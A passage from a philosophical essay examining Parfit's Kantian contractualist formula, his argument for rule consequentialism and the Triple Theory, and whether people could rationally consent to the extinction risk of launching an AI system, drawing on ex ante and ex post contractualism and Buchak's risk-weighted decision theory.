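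The formula works only if it meets what Parfit calls its uniqueness condition. In most cases, there must be exactly one relevant principle that everyone could rationally choose. If there were none, or if everyone could rationally choose either of two seriously conflicting principles, the formula would condemn or permit too many acts. It would matter less if everyone could rationally choose any of several similar principles, because we could choose between them in some other way.

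Parfit's simplest example is a quantity of goods that nobody owns or has a special claim to. The total benefit will be the same however we divide them. Parfit argues that everyone could rationally choose a principle of equal shares, and that nobody could rationally choose a principle that gives them less. Any unequal division gives somebody less, so equal shares is the only principle everyone could rationally choose. A rational egoist would dispute the first claim, because she would always choose more for herself, so the argument depends on Parfit's wide value-based view of reasons.

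This result differs from act utilitarianism, which counts every division of a fixed total as equally good and so permits us to give some people nothing. Even Sidgwick, whom Parfit considered the greatest act utilitarian, could not accept this and added a principle of equality. But dividing a fixed total is an unusually easy case. When the total depends on what we do, we need a more general argument to show that exactly one set of principles passes.

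### Four premises

Parfit gives such an argument near the end of his last lecture. It has four premises.

1. We ought to act on the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. Everyone could rationally choose whatever they would have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone would have sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles, meaning the ones whose acceptance would make things go best.
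4. There are no significantly different principles that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose.

It follows that we ought to act on the optimific principles, which is what rule consequentialists believe.

The first premise is the Kantian Contractualist Formula. The second premise is not always true in ordinary life, because people who don't know the facts may rationally choose what they have no reason to choose. Parfit makes it true by supposing that the choosers know the facts and what reasons these facts give them.

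The third premise needs more support. An outcome is "best", in Parfit's sense, if everyone would have the strongest impartial reasons to want it. The best outcome may not have the greatest sum of benefits, since we may have impartial reasons to want benefits to go to people who are worse off. If a person chose the optimific principles, her choice would make things go best, so she has the strongest impartial reasons to choose them.

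She also has a personal point of view, and the optimific principles might be terrible for her. Parfit believes that we always have sufficient reason to do what is impartially best, and even that you could rationally give up your life to save two strangers. But he doesn't want his argument to depend on this, so he assumes only that each of us has sufficient reason to give any stranger's well-being at least one-millionth of the weight we give our own.

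To show how little this assumes, he starts with money. You are rich, and you could give $10,000 to some of the world's poorest people. Someone who cares about strangers only one-millionth as much as about herself might reasonably keep the money. But suppose that if you gave up your $10,000, the poorest people would receive a thousand billion dollars. They would gain more than a hundred million times as much as you would lose. Divided by a million, their gain is still over a hundred times your loss. You would face this seemingly absurd choice if you had the deciding vote in a referendum on whether a hundred million rich people should each pay a $10,000 tax.

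Choosing principles for everyone is like having that deciding vote, but it affects even more people, because "everyone" includes all the people who will ever live. Parfit imagines a woman, Blue, who will die young, along with the people she loves, if she chooses the optimific principles. If she chooses some significantly different set, things will go much worse for many millions of other people, several million of whom will die young. Parfit says that Blue could rationally give up her life to save a million others, since if she gives each stranger's life one-millionth of the weight she gives her own, their lives together weigh as much as hers. If she also loses four people who matter as much to her as she does to herself, the same calculation requires five million strangers, which is still a small fraction of everyone who will ever live.

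Parfit claims only that it would not be irrational for Blue to choose the optimific principles, which is all his argument needs. She may also have sufficient reason to choose the principles that would save her and her family.

Parfit says that to reject the third premise, we would have to claim that some people have no reason at all to care about the deaths of strangers. But someone could also reject it by holding that strangers matter, but that the reasons they give us add up only to a limit, so that no number of strangers could outweigh her own child. To refute Parfit, however, she would also have to say that a parent who let her child die to save five million people would be acting against reason. We might find such a parent hard to understand, but it's difficult to believe that she is mistaken about her reasons.

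Parfit needs the fourth premise because his view of reasons is so permissive. If people can often rationally choose either what is best for them or what is impartially best, many different principles might pass, and the formula would fail its uniqueness condition. Parfit answers that any significantly worse set of principles would be much worse for some people than the optimific ones. These people could not rationally choose it, because they have personal reasons to reject it and also impartial reasons, since it is worse for many others too. Blue's favorite principles fail for this reason, since millions of other people would die under them. The argument may not rule out principles that are only slightly worse than the optimific ones, so Parfit revises both premises to cover principles that are close to optimific.

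### Setting aside beliefs about right and wrong

Parfit does not allow Blue to object that she could not choose the optimific principles because they would permit wrong acts. As in the test of consent to single acts, the choosers must set aside their beliefs about which acts are wrong, a rule that Parfit calls the Deontic Beliefs Restriction. Without this rule, he argues, the argument would be circular. We would be saying that an act is wrong because nobody could choose a principle permitting it, and that nobody could choose the principle because the act is wrong.

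The restriction also explains why Kantian contractualism leads to consequentialism. When people choose between a principle that lets them kill one person to save five and a principle that forbids it, most who prefer the second believe that it is wrong to kill someone as a means, but they can't appeal to that belief. They can say instead that they would be the one who dies, or that people would live in fear and often misjudge when a killing would save lives. The first reason is personal, and millions of other lives can give people an equally strong reason on the other side, as in Blue's case. The second is about how well things would go. A deontological constraint can therefore pass the test only if accepting it would have good enough effects. Parfit says that if people choose impartially and can't appeal to their beliefs about wrongness, we should expect consequentialist conclusions. He suggests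 that those who want to avoid these conclusions should follow Sidgwick and appeal critically to their beliefs about which acts are wrong.

These beliefs matter at a different stage, when we decide whether to accept the formula. In *Responses*, Parfit writes that if the implications of his theory conflicted with our intuitions too often, we could justifiably reject it. So a person who believes in constraints can still treat that belief as a reason to reject the whole theory, but she can't use it to change what the formula implies.

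In a chapter to which Parfit replied, McNaughton and Rawling asked why we can't simply insist that the wrongness of an act outweighs the impartial reasons for it. Parfit thought the circularity argument was decisive against this. He conceded that the choosers may appeal to the ordinary facts that count against an act. For example, they could choose a principle against breaking promises because people need to cooperate and to know what others will do, but not because breaking promises is wrong.

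Given this concession, it matters how far the ordinary facts give us decisive reasons by themselves. Setiya, in *Wrong-making Reasons*, thinks that the facts that make an act wrong always give us decisive reasons against it, whether or not we think of it as wrong. If so, Setiya argues, we rarely know all those reasons without already knowing what is wrong, and the formula has little practical use. Parfit answers that we set our moral beliefs aside to test them, as a Kantian should, not because we lack them. He also offers Bridge as a possible counterexample, since the fact that someone dies as a means may give us a decisive reason against the act only by making it wrong. If that fact did not make the act wrong, Bridge would be like Tunnel, and we would have sufficient reason to save the five.

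Parfit's reply defends his formula against Setiya, but it also shows that the formula offers little support to someone who believes in constraints. If how a person dies matters only because it makes killing her wrong, the choosers can distinguish Bridge from Tunnel only by the effects of accepting one principle or another. If Setiya is right, the fact that someone dies as a means might still give them a reason after they set wrongness aside. They might then have reason to choose a constraint even where it isn't optimific.

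### Objections to the formula

Some critics deny that the formula has much to do with Kant. In *Can There Be a Kantian Consequentialism?* (2009), Morgan argues that Parfit misrepresents Kant's project, and that no genuinely Kantian theory could lead to a form of consequentialism. McNaughton and Rawling think Parfit gives up the central idea of Kantianism. They quote Stephen Darwall, who says that for Kantians, rational deliberation depends on its own internal, formal features and not on how well it responds to reasons we could establish independently. Parfit starts from such reasons and asks what they permit people to choose.

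Parfit made a similar defense against Simon Kirchin, who accused him of jettisoning too much. He replied that sailors jettison cargo to save the passengers and crew, and that many Kantians had already concluded with regret that Kant's formula could not be made to work. This is a fair answer if we only want to know whether Parfit's version of the formula is true, but a weaker one if he wants to claim that Kantians and consequentialists agree, because a Kantian who rejects his view of reasons has no cause to accept that version.

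Rosen attacks the formula itself in *Might Kantian Contractualism Be the Supreme Principle of Morality?* (2009), arguing that it faces a class of "annoying counterexamples", and that a version that avoids them is too complex and ad hoc to be a supreme principle. One of Rosen's objections, which Nebel (2012) discusses in a blog post, involves a gremlin who might destroy the world. The problem seems to be that accepting a principle can have effects unrelated to acting on it. If the gremlin punished people for their beliefs, the best principles to accept might be whichever ones appeased it. Nebel suggests avoiding this by asking which principles it would be best for everyone to follow, rather than to accept. The gremlin would then cause trouble only if nothing anyone did could stop it, and in that case it wouldn't matter what anyone did.

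Nebel raises a further problem about people who would act the same way whatever principles they accepted. In their world, every set of principles ties for best. A commenter on the post saw no difficulty, because these people still ought to follow the best principles, and there are just many of them. But a tie is surely the wrong result if the tied principles include some that permit murder.

These cases are far-fetched, and someone looking for rules about AI could probably ignore them. Rosen's charge of complexity is harder to dismiss. Parfit came to think that rule consequentialists should consider what would happen if everyone accepted a principle, and if various smaller numbers of people did. This is sensible, since no principle is ever accepted by everyone, but it makes the supreme principle of morality much harder to state.

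### Objections to the claim that everyone could choose the optimific principles

In *Must Kantian Contractualism and Rule-consequentialism Converge?*, Hooker (2014) says that Parfit seems to equate impartial reasons with agent-neutral ones, which are reasons for everyone to want the same thing. Hooker thinks this is a mistake, since some agent-neutral considerations are silly and others aren't impartial. For example, everyone could want the people of one particular town to prosper, and this aim would be agent-neutral but not impartial. Conversely, the rule that parents should look after their own children gives each parent a different aim but treats all parents alike.

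Parfit needs the choosers' impartial reasons to favor the same principles that rule consequentialists favor. Hooker thinks this is unlikely unless the same impartial reasons determine the choice in both theories. Parfit's definition of "best" seems to meet this condition, because it makes the goodness of outcomes depend on the impartial reasons that everyone has. But this works only if rule consequentialists use "best" in his sense. A rule consequentialist who measures outcomes by total happiness, for example, may favor different principles.

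McNaughton and Rawling have a different worry. On Parfit's view, both personal and impartial reasons bear on what we should do on a particular occasion, but impartial reasons outweigh personal ones when we choose principles. If your reasons as a whole favor one act and the principles require another, Parfit could say that the wrongness of breaking the principles is a further reason to obey them. McNaughton and Rawling object that this counts some reasons twice, first in determining the principles and again as part of the wrongness.

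Parfit has a good answer to the first part of this objection. Impartial reasons are stronger when we choose principles, because the choice affects many more people. You might keep your leg if losing it would benefit only one stranger, but not if it would benefit millions. His answer on double counting depends on what "wrong" means. Parfit agrees that if an act is wrong only in the sense that we have decisive moral reasons against it, its wrongness adds nothing to those reasons. But he thinks people also use the word in other senses, in which an act's wrongness can give us a further reason not to do it. If McNaughton and Rawling are right that it can't, a person may sometimes have sufficient reason to break the best principles. That would not undermine the argument for rule consequentialism, but it would give us less reason to care about its conclusion.

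Otsuka (2009), in *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, challenges the third premise more directly by disputing Parfit's claim that the choosers would lack decisive reasons to choose principles that support prohibitions on harming people. If they have such reasons, and these principles differ from the optimific ones, they could not rationally choose the optimific ones.

If the choosers care only about how long people live, Blue's sums apply to White as well, and she could rationally choose a principle under which she dies on the bridge, provided that it saves enough other people. A defender of prohibitions therefore needs a decisive reason that larger numbers can't outweigh. Perhaps White has reason to want to be someone whom others may not use, even if fewer people would live as a result. Parfit would presumably reply that this just restates the belief that it would be wrong to use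 her. That isn't obvious, because people seem to care about having control over their own bodies in much the same way as they care about friendship or knowledge, without first having a theory of what is wrong. It is harder to show that this reason is decisive, since it would then have to be irrational for White to give up that status to save millions.

### Could anything else pass?

The fourth premise, or at least Parfit's defense of it, seems to me the more vulnerable of the two, because he assumes that worse principles are always much worse for somebody. His own work on future generations casts doubt on this. In *Responses*, Parfit imagines a choice between two energy policies, one of which would greatly lower the quality of life in later centuries. The choice would also affect who is born. The people who live under the worse policy would never have existed under the better one, so it isn't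 worse for any of them.

People alive now might have personal reasons to choose a principle that permits the worse policy, if the policy gives them cheaper energy. The people who would later exist because of the policy have no personal reason to reject the principle, provided that their lives are worth living. Everyone still has impartial reasons against it, but on Parfit's view personal reasons are sometimes sufficient even when impartial reasons favor a different choice. So perhaps everyone could rationally choose either this principle or the optimific one, which forbids the policy. The formula would then fail its uniqueness condition. Parfit could avoid this by saying that the impartial reasons are decisive because so many future lives are at stake. But that claim is much stronger than what the one-millionth weight supports, which is only that people *may* choose what is impartially best.

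### The Triple Theory

Parfit wanted to bring a third theory into the agreement: Scanlon's contractualism, on which we should follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit calls it one of the two best versions of contractualism, along with a revised Kantian theory. But as Scanlon first stated it, the theory would often conflict with rule consequentialism, because each person could object to a principle only because of its effects on a single individual.

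Parfit thinks Scanlon should drop this restriction. Suppose a principle requires doctors to give one person twenty more years of life instead of giving a thousand people five more years each. No individual in the larger group would lose as much as the one person would gain, but together they would lose 5,000 years. Parfit thinks these people could reasonably reject the principle. He would also let people object that a principle makes things go worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular, as can happen with the choice of energy policy.

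Parfit believes that, with these changes, all three theories support the same principles, and he combines them into the Triple Theory. On this theory, an act is wrong just when it is disallowed by a principle that is optimific, that is one of the only principles everyone could rationally will, and that nobody could reasonably reject.

This agreement mattered a great deal to Parfit because, as Suikkanen explains, he feared that major disagreements between rational inquirers would undermine our conviction that some things really matter. He compared the rival theorists to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. McNaughton and Rawling are unimpressed, since theories modified to agree will of course agree. Hooker (2021) makes a friendlier version of the same point in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*. Parfit tests theories partly by how well they fit our intuitions about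 right and wrong, so the surviving versions unsurprisingly have similar implications. Hooker thinks Parfit should have added common-sense morality, making a Quadruple Theory, and perhaps virtue ethics as well.

It is also unclear how many theories remain once they agree about which acts are wrong. The philosopher Marius Baumann argues that this poses a dilemma for Parfit. If there are still three theories, they condemn the same acts for different reasons. A consequentialist says these acts are wrong because of the outcomes, while a Kantian says they are wrong because not everyone could will the principles that permit them. If the three explanations conflict and nothing favors one over the others, someone who worries about disagreement as much as Parfit did should doubt all three.

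If there is only one theory, Baumann argues, it isn't consequentialist at all. Parfit calls it only one-third consequentialist because it takes consequentialism's principles but not its account of why we ought to follow them. Baumann replies that this account is what makes someone a consequentialist. If he is right, most of the theorists who converge on the theory were wrong about what kind of theory they were developing.

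Baumann seems right that Parfit hasn't reconciled the traditions in the way he hoped. But this does less damage to the four-premise argument, which doesn't include any claim about how Kantians and consequentialists should explain their verdicts. If that argument works, anyone who starts from the formula must accept the optimific principles. Still, given Baumann's dilemma, we shouldn't count an AI policy as three times as well justified because it passes all three tests. Two of the tests are in the Triple Theory partly because Parfit revised them until they matched the third.

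### Why the result is not a license to maximize expected value

Parfit thought that the Kantian Contractualist Formula gives us an argument against act consequentialism. If everyone believed it right to do whatever would make things go best, things would probably go worse than if people had certain other moral beliefs. Some people therefore could not rationally choose that everyone accept act consequentialism, so by the formula we should reject it. Rule consequentialists don't judge each decision by its expected value, so an AI developer can't use the argument for rule consequentialism to claim that Kantians should. The Consent Principle, which applies to single acts, gives no such argument against act consequentialism.

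The two approaches can give different answers in the case of the town with the drug in its water supply. The drug gives each resident five more years if it works and takes forty if it doesn't. Suppose that many companies have such drugs and that each puts the chance of disaster at 1%. Half of them are right, but for the other half the true figure is 30%. Each company will go ahead if it acts on its own estimate. If a principle lets them all do so, the average chance of disaster is 15.5%, and the residents lose about two years each on average (0.845 × 5 − 0.155 × 40 = −1.975). A careful act consequentialist would allow for this by distrusting her own estimate. But a principle has to work for the people who will actually apply it, including those who are careless or have money at stake.

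Parfit's other reasons have more to do with people's motives. Hooker reports that Parfit returned to the subject in the third volume of *On What Matters*, which discusses act consequentialism more than any other theory, and again favored rule consequentialism. Parfit argued there that if we all cared equally about everyone, we would love nobody strongly, and life would be much worse. He also thought rule consequentialists could better explain why acts like polluting are wrong, where each person's contribution makes no perceptible difference to anyone but the combined effect is terrible. Hooker adds that a principle has to be worth the effort of teaching it. Very complicated or demanding principles may have good effects when people follow them perfectly, but few people will.

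A familiar objection is that rule consequentialists are inconsistent, because if all that matters is how well things go, there seems to be no reason to obey a principle when breaking it would do more good. Parfit thinks the Kantian formula helps answer this objection, since a Kantian need not say that only outcomes matter. She can say that we ought to act on the principles that everyone could rationally choose, which happen to be the optimific ones, and that breaking them is therefore wrong even when it would do more good.

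Optimific principles may therefore include rules against killing or endangering people that hold even when someone calculates that breaking them would be worthwhile. McNaughton and Rawling call these only "quasi" constraints. If people loved bloodshed so much that it was too hard to change them, the best rules might permit something like gladiatorial contests. A believer in real constraints thinks that whether killing the innocent is wrong doesn't depend on how hard it is to teach people not to do it. The most plausible versions of rule consequentialism also let people break a rule to prevent a disaster, so none of their prohibitions is absolute.

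Parfit replied that he was arguing that the Kantian formula implies rule consequentialism, and could leave open which constraints the two would support. This is true, but anyone who wants to use the formula to claim that nobody may risk her life without her agreement has to show that things would go better if people accepted a principle requiring such agreement.

McNaughton and Rawling also complain that rule consequentialists treat morality like a legal code, and ask why it should be simple or easy to obey. This is a reasonable complaint about how friends should treat each other. It has less force against rules for companies and governments, which people need to be able to teach, check and enforce.

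A developer might also try to keep the freedom to act on expected value by arguing that things would go best if most people followed strict rules while a few, who are unusually good at judging consequences, did whatever had the highest expected value. According to Hooker, Parfit considered a mixed population of this kind and rejected it because everyone ought to have the same moral beliefs, since moral truths are not true only for certain people. Hooker finds this surprising, because Parfit had long distinguished between true beliefs and the beliefs it would be best for people to have. Parfit could have answered more simply that a special permission for experts to take risks with other people's lives is itself a principle for everyone to accept, and that the people whose lives are at risk must be able to choose it too.

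## Consenting to a risk rather than to an outcome

White knows that she will die if we open the trap-door, and Blue knows that she will die young if she chooses the optimific principles. But AI developers can tell people only that a system might kill everyone and might do a great deal of good, so people would be consenting to a risk rather than to a known outcome.

The Consent Principle is hard to apply to risks, because it concerns what people could choose if they knew all the relevant facts. Parfit has a good reason to assume this knowledge. He wants to know what reasons people have, and facts can give people reasons they don't know about. Suppose walnuts would kill you, but only your doctor knows this. If you ask whether you have any reason to avoid certain foods, the doctor should say yes. It may be rational for you to eat walnuts, given what you believe, but you have a very strong reason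 not to.

Suppose that a company is about to launch an AI system that, on the best evidence, has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Someone who knew all the relevant facts would know how the launch will turn out. If the system will kill everyone, nobody could rationally consent to the launch, but everyone could if it will cure diseases and harm nobody. The 5% therefore makes no difference to whether the launch passes the test. A reckless company that takes a 90% risk passes if it gets lucky, while a careful one that takes a one-in-a-billion risk fails if it is unlucky. Nobody can apply this test before the launch, because nobody yet knows the outcome.

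### Three senses of "wrong"

Parfit discusses ignorance in chapter 7 of *On What Matters*, where he distinguishes several senses of "wrong". *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense when it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

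An act can be wrong in one of these senses but not in another. In the magazine's example, someone takes candy from a baby for fun, without knowing that the candy is poisoned. This is wrong in the belief-relative sense, but because it saves the baby's life, it is not wrong in the fact-relative sense. Suppose a company launches an AI system that it feels sure is safe, although its own tests give it strong reasons to think otherwise. If the system happens to be harmless, the launch is wrong only in the evidence-relative sense.

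*A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter 2012) discusses Parfit's Mine Shafts example. A hundred miners are in one of two shafts, and we don't know which. Floodwater is rising, and we have to decide where to let it go. If we flood one shaft, we have a 50% chance of saving all the miners and a 50% chance of killing them all. If we flood both, we will certainly save 90.

Flooding both shafts is certain to be wrong in the fact-relative sense, because someone who knew where the miners were would flood the empty shaft and save all 100. It is still clearly what we should do, since it saves 90 people, while flooding one shaft saves 50 on average. If we tried to maximize our chance of doing what is right in the fact-relative sense, we would flood one shaft and have a 50% chance of killing all 100. Parfit concludes that we can ignore this sense when deciding what to do.

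Developers who want to apply the Consent Principle should presumably ignore its fact-relative version too. On a natural reconstruction of the principle, it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to if they had all the available evidence and knew nothing more.

The words "nothing more" matter because, as Kiesewetter points out, our beliefs in Mine Shafts are already true. We believe the miners are in one shaft or the other, and they are. So if we ask what would be wrong if our beliefs were true, as Parfit's definition requires, we again get the fact-relative answer, which is to flood the empty shaft. The people whose consent we imagine must therefore share our uncertainty as well as our evidence.

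Kiesewetter's main objection concerns Parfit's view that only facts give us reasons. When our beliefs are false, Parfit thinks, we have merely "apparent reasons", which don't count in favor of anything. But he also says that we must rely on our beliefs and evidence when we decide what to do, so the "ought" that we need in practice may not be supported by any real reasons. Rational consent has the same problem, because Parfit defines it in terms of sufficient reasons. Strictly speaking, on his view people have reasons to accept or refuse what the system will actually do, but none that concern a 5% risk. We could avoid this by allowing the state of the evidence to give people reasons. If a company's tests found signs of danger, that is a fact whatever the system goes on to do. This would change Parfit's account of reasons, but it seems better than giving up on consent to risks.

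We also have to decide whose evidence counts. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the available evidence from the evidence available to the person acting, and both from what other people know. A company that tests its systems in private has evidence that the public lacks. If we imagined people consenting on the public evidence alone, the company could make a risk look acceptable by keeping bad results secret. We should therefore imagine them knowing at least everything the company knows.

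### Where expected value comes in

With this change, people consent to a set of chances. The obvious way for a resident of the town where a company wants to drug the water to weigh her chances is by their expected value, so she may well start with the same calculation as an act consequentialist.

She may reach a different answer, because she starts from her own prospects rather than the town's total. Suppose a different drug gives ten residents a 10% chance of dying forty years early and gives each of the other 990 an extra month. The town can expect to lose 40 years of life and gain 82.5. But if she is one of the ten, she can expect to lose four years, and the most she could say in favor of the drug is that many other people would each gain a month. That probably does not give her sufficient reason to accept it.

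Parfit's revised principle concerns unconditional consent that people could give in advance. It seems to suit risks, since anyone who learned that she had lost would want to withdraw her consent. In his example, surgery before anesthetics, patients could rationally agree that the surgeon should carry on even if they later begged him to stop, because they knew that pain would distort their judgment. But someone who loses a gamble knows more when she changes her mind than she did when she agreed.

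### Judging risks before or after the event

Contractualists disagree about whether the standpoint before the gamble or the one after it counts. Most of the debate concerns Scanlon's theory of reasonable rejection. Suikkanen (2019) sets out the two positions in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*. On the *ex ante* view, people object to a principle because of the prospects it gives them, so they discount a possible harm by its improbability. On the *ex post* view, they object because of what the principle ends up doing to them, and they don't discount the harm.

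In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with a case called Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a paralyzed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, with each child's fate independent of the others'. If we chose the second, we would expect about a thousand children to die, and at least one death would be practically certain.

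On the ex post view, we must choose the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg. This seems wrong. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), which criticizes Frick, illustrates his reasoning by giving full health a value of 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. If there were only one child, we would choose the second for her sake, and Frick thinks of the choice for a million children as a million such decisions. We could tell every child, including those who will die, that we did what was in her best interest.

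The ex post view's problems extend well beyond vaccines. Suikkanen notes that it might also forbid aviation and bridge building, since we know that these will kill somebody.

The ex ante view has the opposite problem, because it can let us do terrible things to people as long as nobody knows beforehand who they will be. Scanlon originally rejected it for this reason. For example, a rule that forced a few randomly chosen people to undergo dangerous medical experiments might be in everyone's interest before the choice is made.

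Rüger makes a similar objection with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass. The villain will either shoot at that box and kill the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave those hostages disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If we can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save that person. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage is, for all we know, equally likely to be in any of them. Each can then expect a well-being of 9.62 if the villain kills one hostage and 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so on the ex ante view we should let him kill the one. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the boxes are transparent.

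Scanlon has moved some way toward Frick. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon argued that we should sometimes assess risks ex ante. In a later essay in Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021), he considers whether to spend money on rescuing a few trapped miners or on making the mine safer, which would lower each current miner's risk of being trapped from 3% to 1%. He is convinced by Frick's argument for assessing the second option ex ante. Each miner then has only a small reason to want the improvements, so it seems we should rescue the trapped miners. But if the mine employs a thousand people, the improvements would prevent about 20 of them from being trapped later. Frick thinks we may have to count those lives in a way that doesn't depend on any individual's complaint. Scanlon suggests that the number of people affected might instead make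 the trapped miners' demand unreasonable, but he isn't sure what we ought to do.

In the same essay, Scanlon discusses a point of Frick's that raises a difficulty for arguments from rational consent to a gamble. Someone might have sufficient reason to join a body lottery, whose members give up vital organs if they are drawn, because joining would raise her own life expectancy. It does not follow that we could require her to give up her organs if she had never joined. Part of what makes it reasonable to accept the scheme is that she accepts it voluntarily. Similarly, even if everyone could rationally choose to gamble on AI, a developer who launches a system makes that choice for them.

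Neither side's main argument was designed for extinction. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, who defends the ex post view, imagines a hundred laborers about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. We know that the mine will injure one of them, and she argues that not knowing which one gives us no reason to discount that person's complaint. But when a company launches a dangerous AI system, there may well be no victims, and if there are any, there may be eight billion.

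An ex post contractualist could wait to see what happens, but that brings back the problem with full information. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* calls it a paradox in Scanlon's original theory that an act's wrongness depends on its consequences. If she instead let everyone who might die object at full strength, however unlikely their deaths, she would have to forbid a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction, even to get a cure for cancer. So for extinction it seems hard to avoid discounting harms by their probability, whatever we think about vaccines.

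Some philosophers want to combine the two views. Suikkanen would let people object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they have had to live with. Francis, who criticizes both views, thinks we should sometimes prevent a small risk that very many people will suffer serious harm, even if this means not saving a few people who are certain to suffer the same harm. That would count against a developer who cites particular patients AI could save and treats everyone else's small risk as negligible.

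### Separate risks and shared risks

Suppose a million people live on an island, and each faces a one-in-a-million risk of death. In one case the risks are independent, as they might be if everyone took a drug with a rare fatal side effect. In the other, a single event has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
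| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | About 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance that at least one person dies | About 63% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that everyone dies | 1 in 10^6,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the islanders care only about how long they themselves will live, they have no reason to prefer one case to the other, so the ex ante view treats the two cases alike. Ex post contractualists might even prefer the shared risk, because it will almost certainly leave nobody with a complaint, whereas the independent risks will probably kill someone. An egalitarian might also prefer the shared risk, since nobody would end up worse off than anybody else.

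Most people care about more than their own survival. A father who dies from the drug can expect his children to outlive him and other people to finish his work. If the shared event happens, his children die too and his work goes unfinished. But the shared event also spares the islanders grief, because nobody is left to mourn. So their personal reasons don't all favor the same risk.

Their impartial reasons seem to count more clearly against the shared risk. Let *L* be the loss when one person dies, and suppose that the death of the whole population is worse than a million separate deaths by an amount *E*. *E* might include the end of the islanders' language and of everything they were trying to achieve together. The expected loss from the independent risks is *L*, plus an amount too small to matter. The expected loss from the shared risk is *L* + *E*/1,000,000. If *E* is large enough, it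 could be rational to accept the drug and irrational to accept the shared risk, even though each person is equally likely to die either way. For humanity as a whole, *E* might also include the loss of everyone who would have been born later.

A developer can't justify a risk of extinction just by pointing out that people already accept similar chances of death when they drive or take medicines. Those risks are mostly independent from one person to the next, and society carries on whoever dies.

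### What the risk would buy

In Lifeboat, White could rationally accept her death because the five live. If an AI system kills everyone, nobody lives as a result. Even a perfect altruist would have no reason to accept a launch that she knew would kill everyone, so such a launch clearly fails the fact-relative test.

The benefits of a successful launch can't take the place of the five if we look only at outcomes, because the deaths and the benefits belong to different possible futures, so no one's death leads to another person's cure. But people would be accepting a risk, and the risk comes with a chance of the benefits. A patient might sensibly choose a dangerous operation to restore her sight. If she dies on the operating table, her death has achieved nothing, but her choice may still have been rational.

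A gamble on AI is in one way easier to accept than White's death, because the people who would lose are the same people who would otherwise gain, so nobody is giving up her life for strangers. But some stand to gain more than others. A woman with a fatal disease might gain forty years from a cure, and a healthy woman of the same age much less, while the company's shareholders would also make money.

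The gamble is harder to accept in another way. The children in Mass Vaccination will all die if we do nothing, and the five in Lifeboat will drown if we save White. But if nobody launches the AI system, most people will go on living for decades. The developer's best reply is that many people will die of diseases that AI could have cured. These deaths could count in favor of launching the system, as the deaths of the five count in favor of saving them instead of White, provided that the system would prevent these deaths and nobody could prevent them more safely.

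### How cautious a rational person may be

Two people can agree about how likely and how good or bad each outcome of a gamble is, and still disagree about whether to take it. Under the traditional theory of rational choice, they should choose whatever has the highest expected utility, a measure of how good the outcomes are for them. The theory allows some caution, because a person may value five extra years at the end of her life less than five years now.

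The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people may rationally be more cautious than this. They can give the worse outcomes extra weight simply because they are worse. Suppose that a gamble has a good outcome worth *b*, with probability *p*, and a bad outcome worth *w*. On Buchak's theory, its value is

*w* + *r*(*p*) × (*b* − *w*),

where *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) is just *p*, this is the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², she is cautious, and a 90% chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts as only 81%.

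Suppose a resident has forty years to live without the drug, and would have forty-five if it worked and none if it didn't. If she counts every year equally, she should accept when *r*(*p*) × 45 is more than 40. If she goes by expected value, the highest risk she should accept is 11.1%, the same as the act consequentialist's limit. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², her limit is 5.7%, and if it is *p*³, just under 4%. At a 5% risk, the median in the survey of AI researchers, she would take the drug in the first two cases and refuse it in the third.

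Defenders of expected utility object that Buchak's cautious people break the attractive rule that we should ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. Buchak accepts that they break it but denies that this makes them irrational. Another common defense of expected value is that good and bad luck tend to even out over many independent gambles. This is a good argument for a hospital that treats thousands of patients, but a much weaker one when everyone faces a single gamble together and will not get another if they lose.

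If Buchak is right, there are some risks that people could rationally either accept or refuse. Parfit's views also imply this, for a different reason. In *Responses*, Parfit says that when we compare very different things, neither may be better than the other, and that this can remain true even if we improve one of them. So if someone could rationally either accept or refuse a 5% risk for the sake of some benefit, cutting the risk to 4.9% need not make it irrational for her to refuse.

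A person could rationally accept the risk and could also rationally refuse it, because a reason can be sufficient without being decisive. This favors the developer, since the Consent Principle requires only that she could rationally accept. Showing that she could rationally refuse doesn't show that the launch fails the principle. But the developer can't conclude that people who refuse are being irrational.

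Suppose, for illustration, that the three attitudes in the drug example cover the range of reasonable caution. Between about 4% and 11%, the residents could rationally consent to either choice, so the principle permits the company to put the drug in the water or leave it out. Below 4%, if the residents have no other reasons to refuse the drug, they could not rationally consent to going without it, so the principle would forbid the company to withhold it.

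This assumes that a cautious resident could rationally take a bolder view of risk. Buchak treats a person's attitude to risk as her own, like a preference. If that is right, a cautious resident may be irrational to accept a 10% risk, and the company would have to respect the most cautious resident's limit. On Parfit's view, our reasons don't come from our preferences, so every resident could rationally accept any risk that the boldest reasonable attitude allows.

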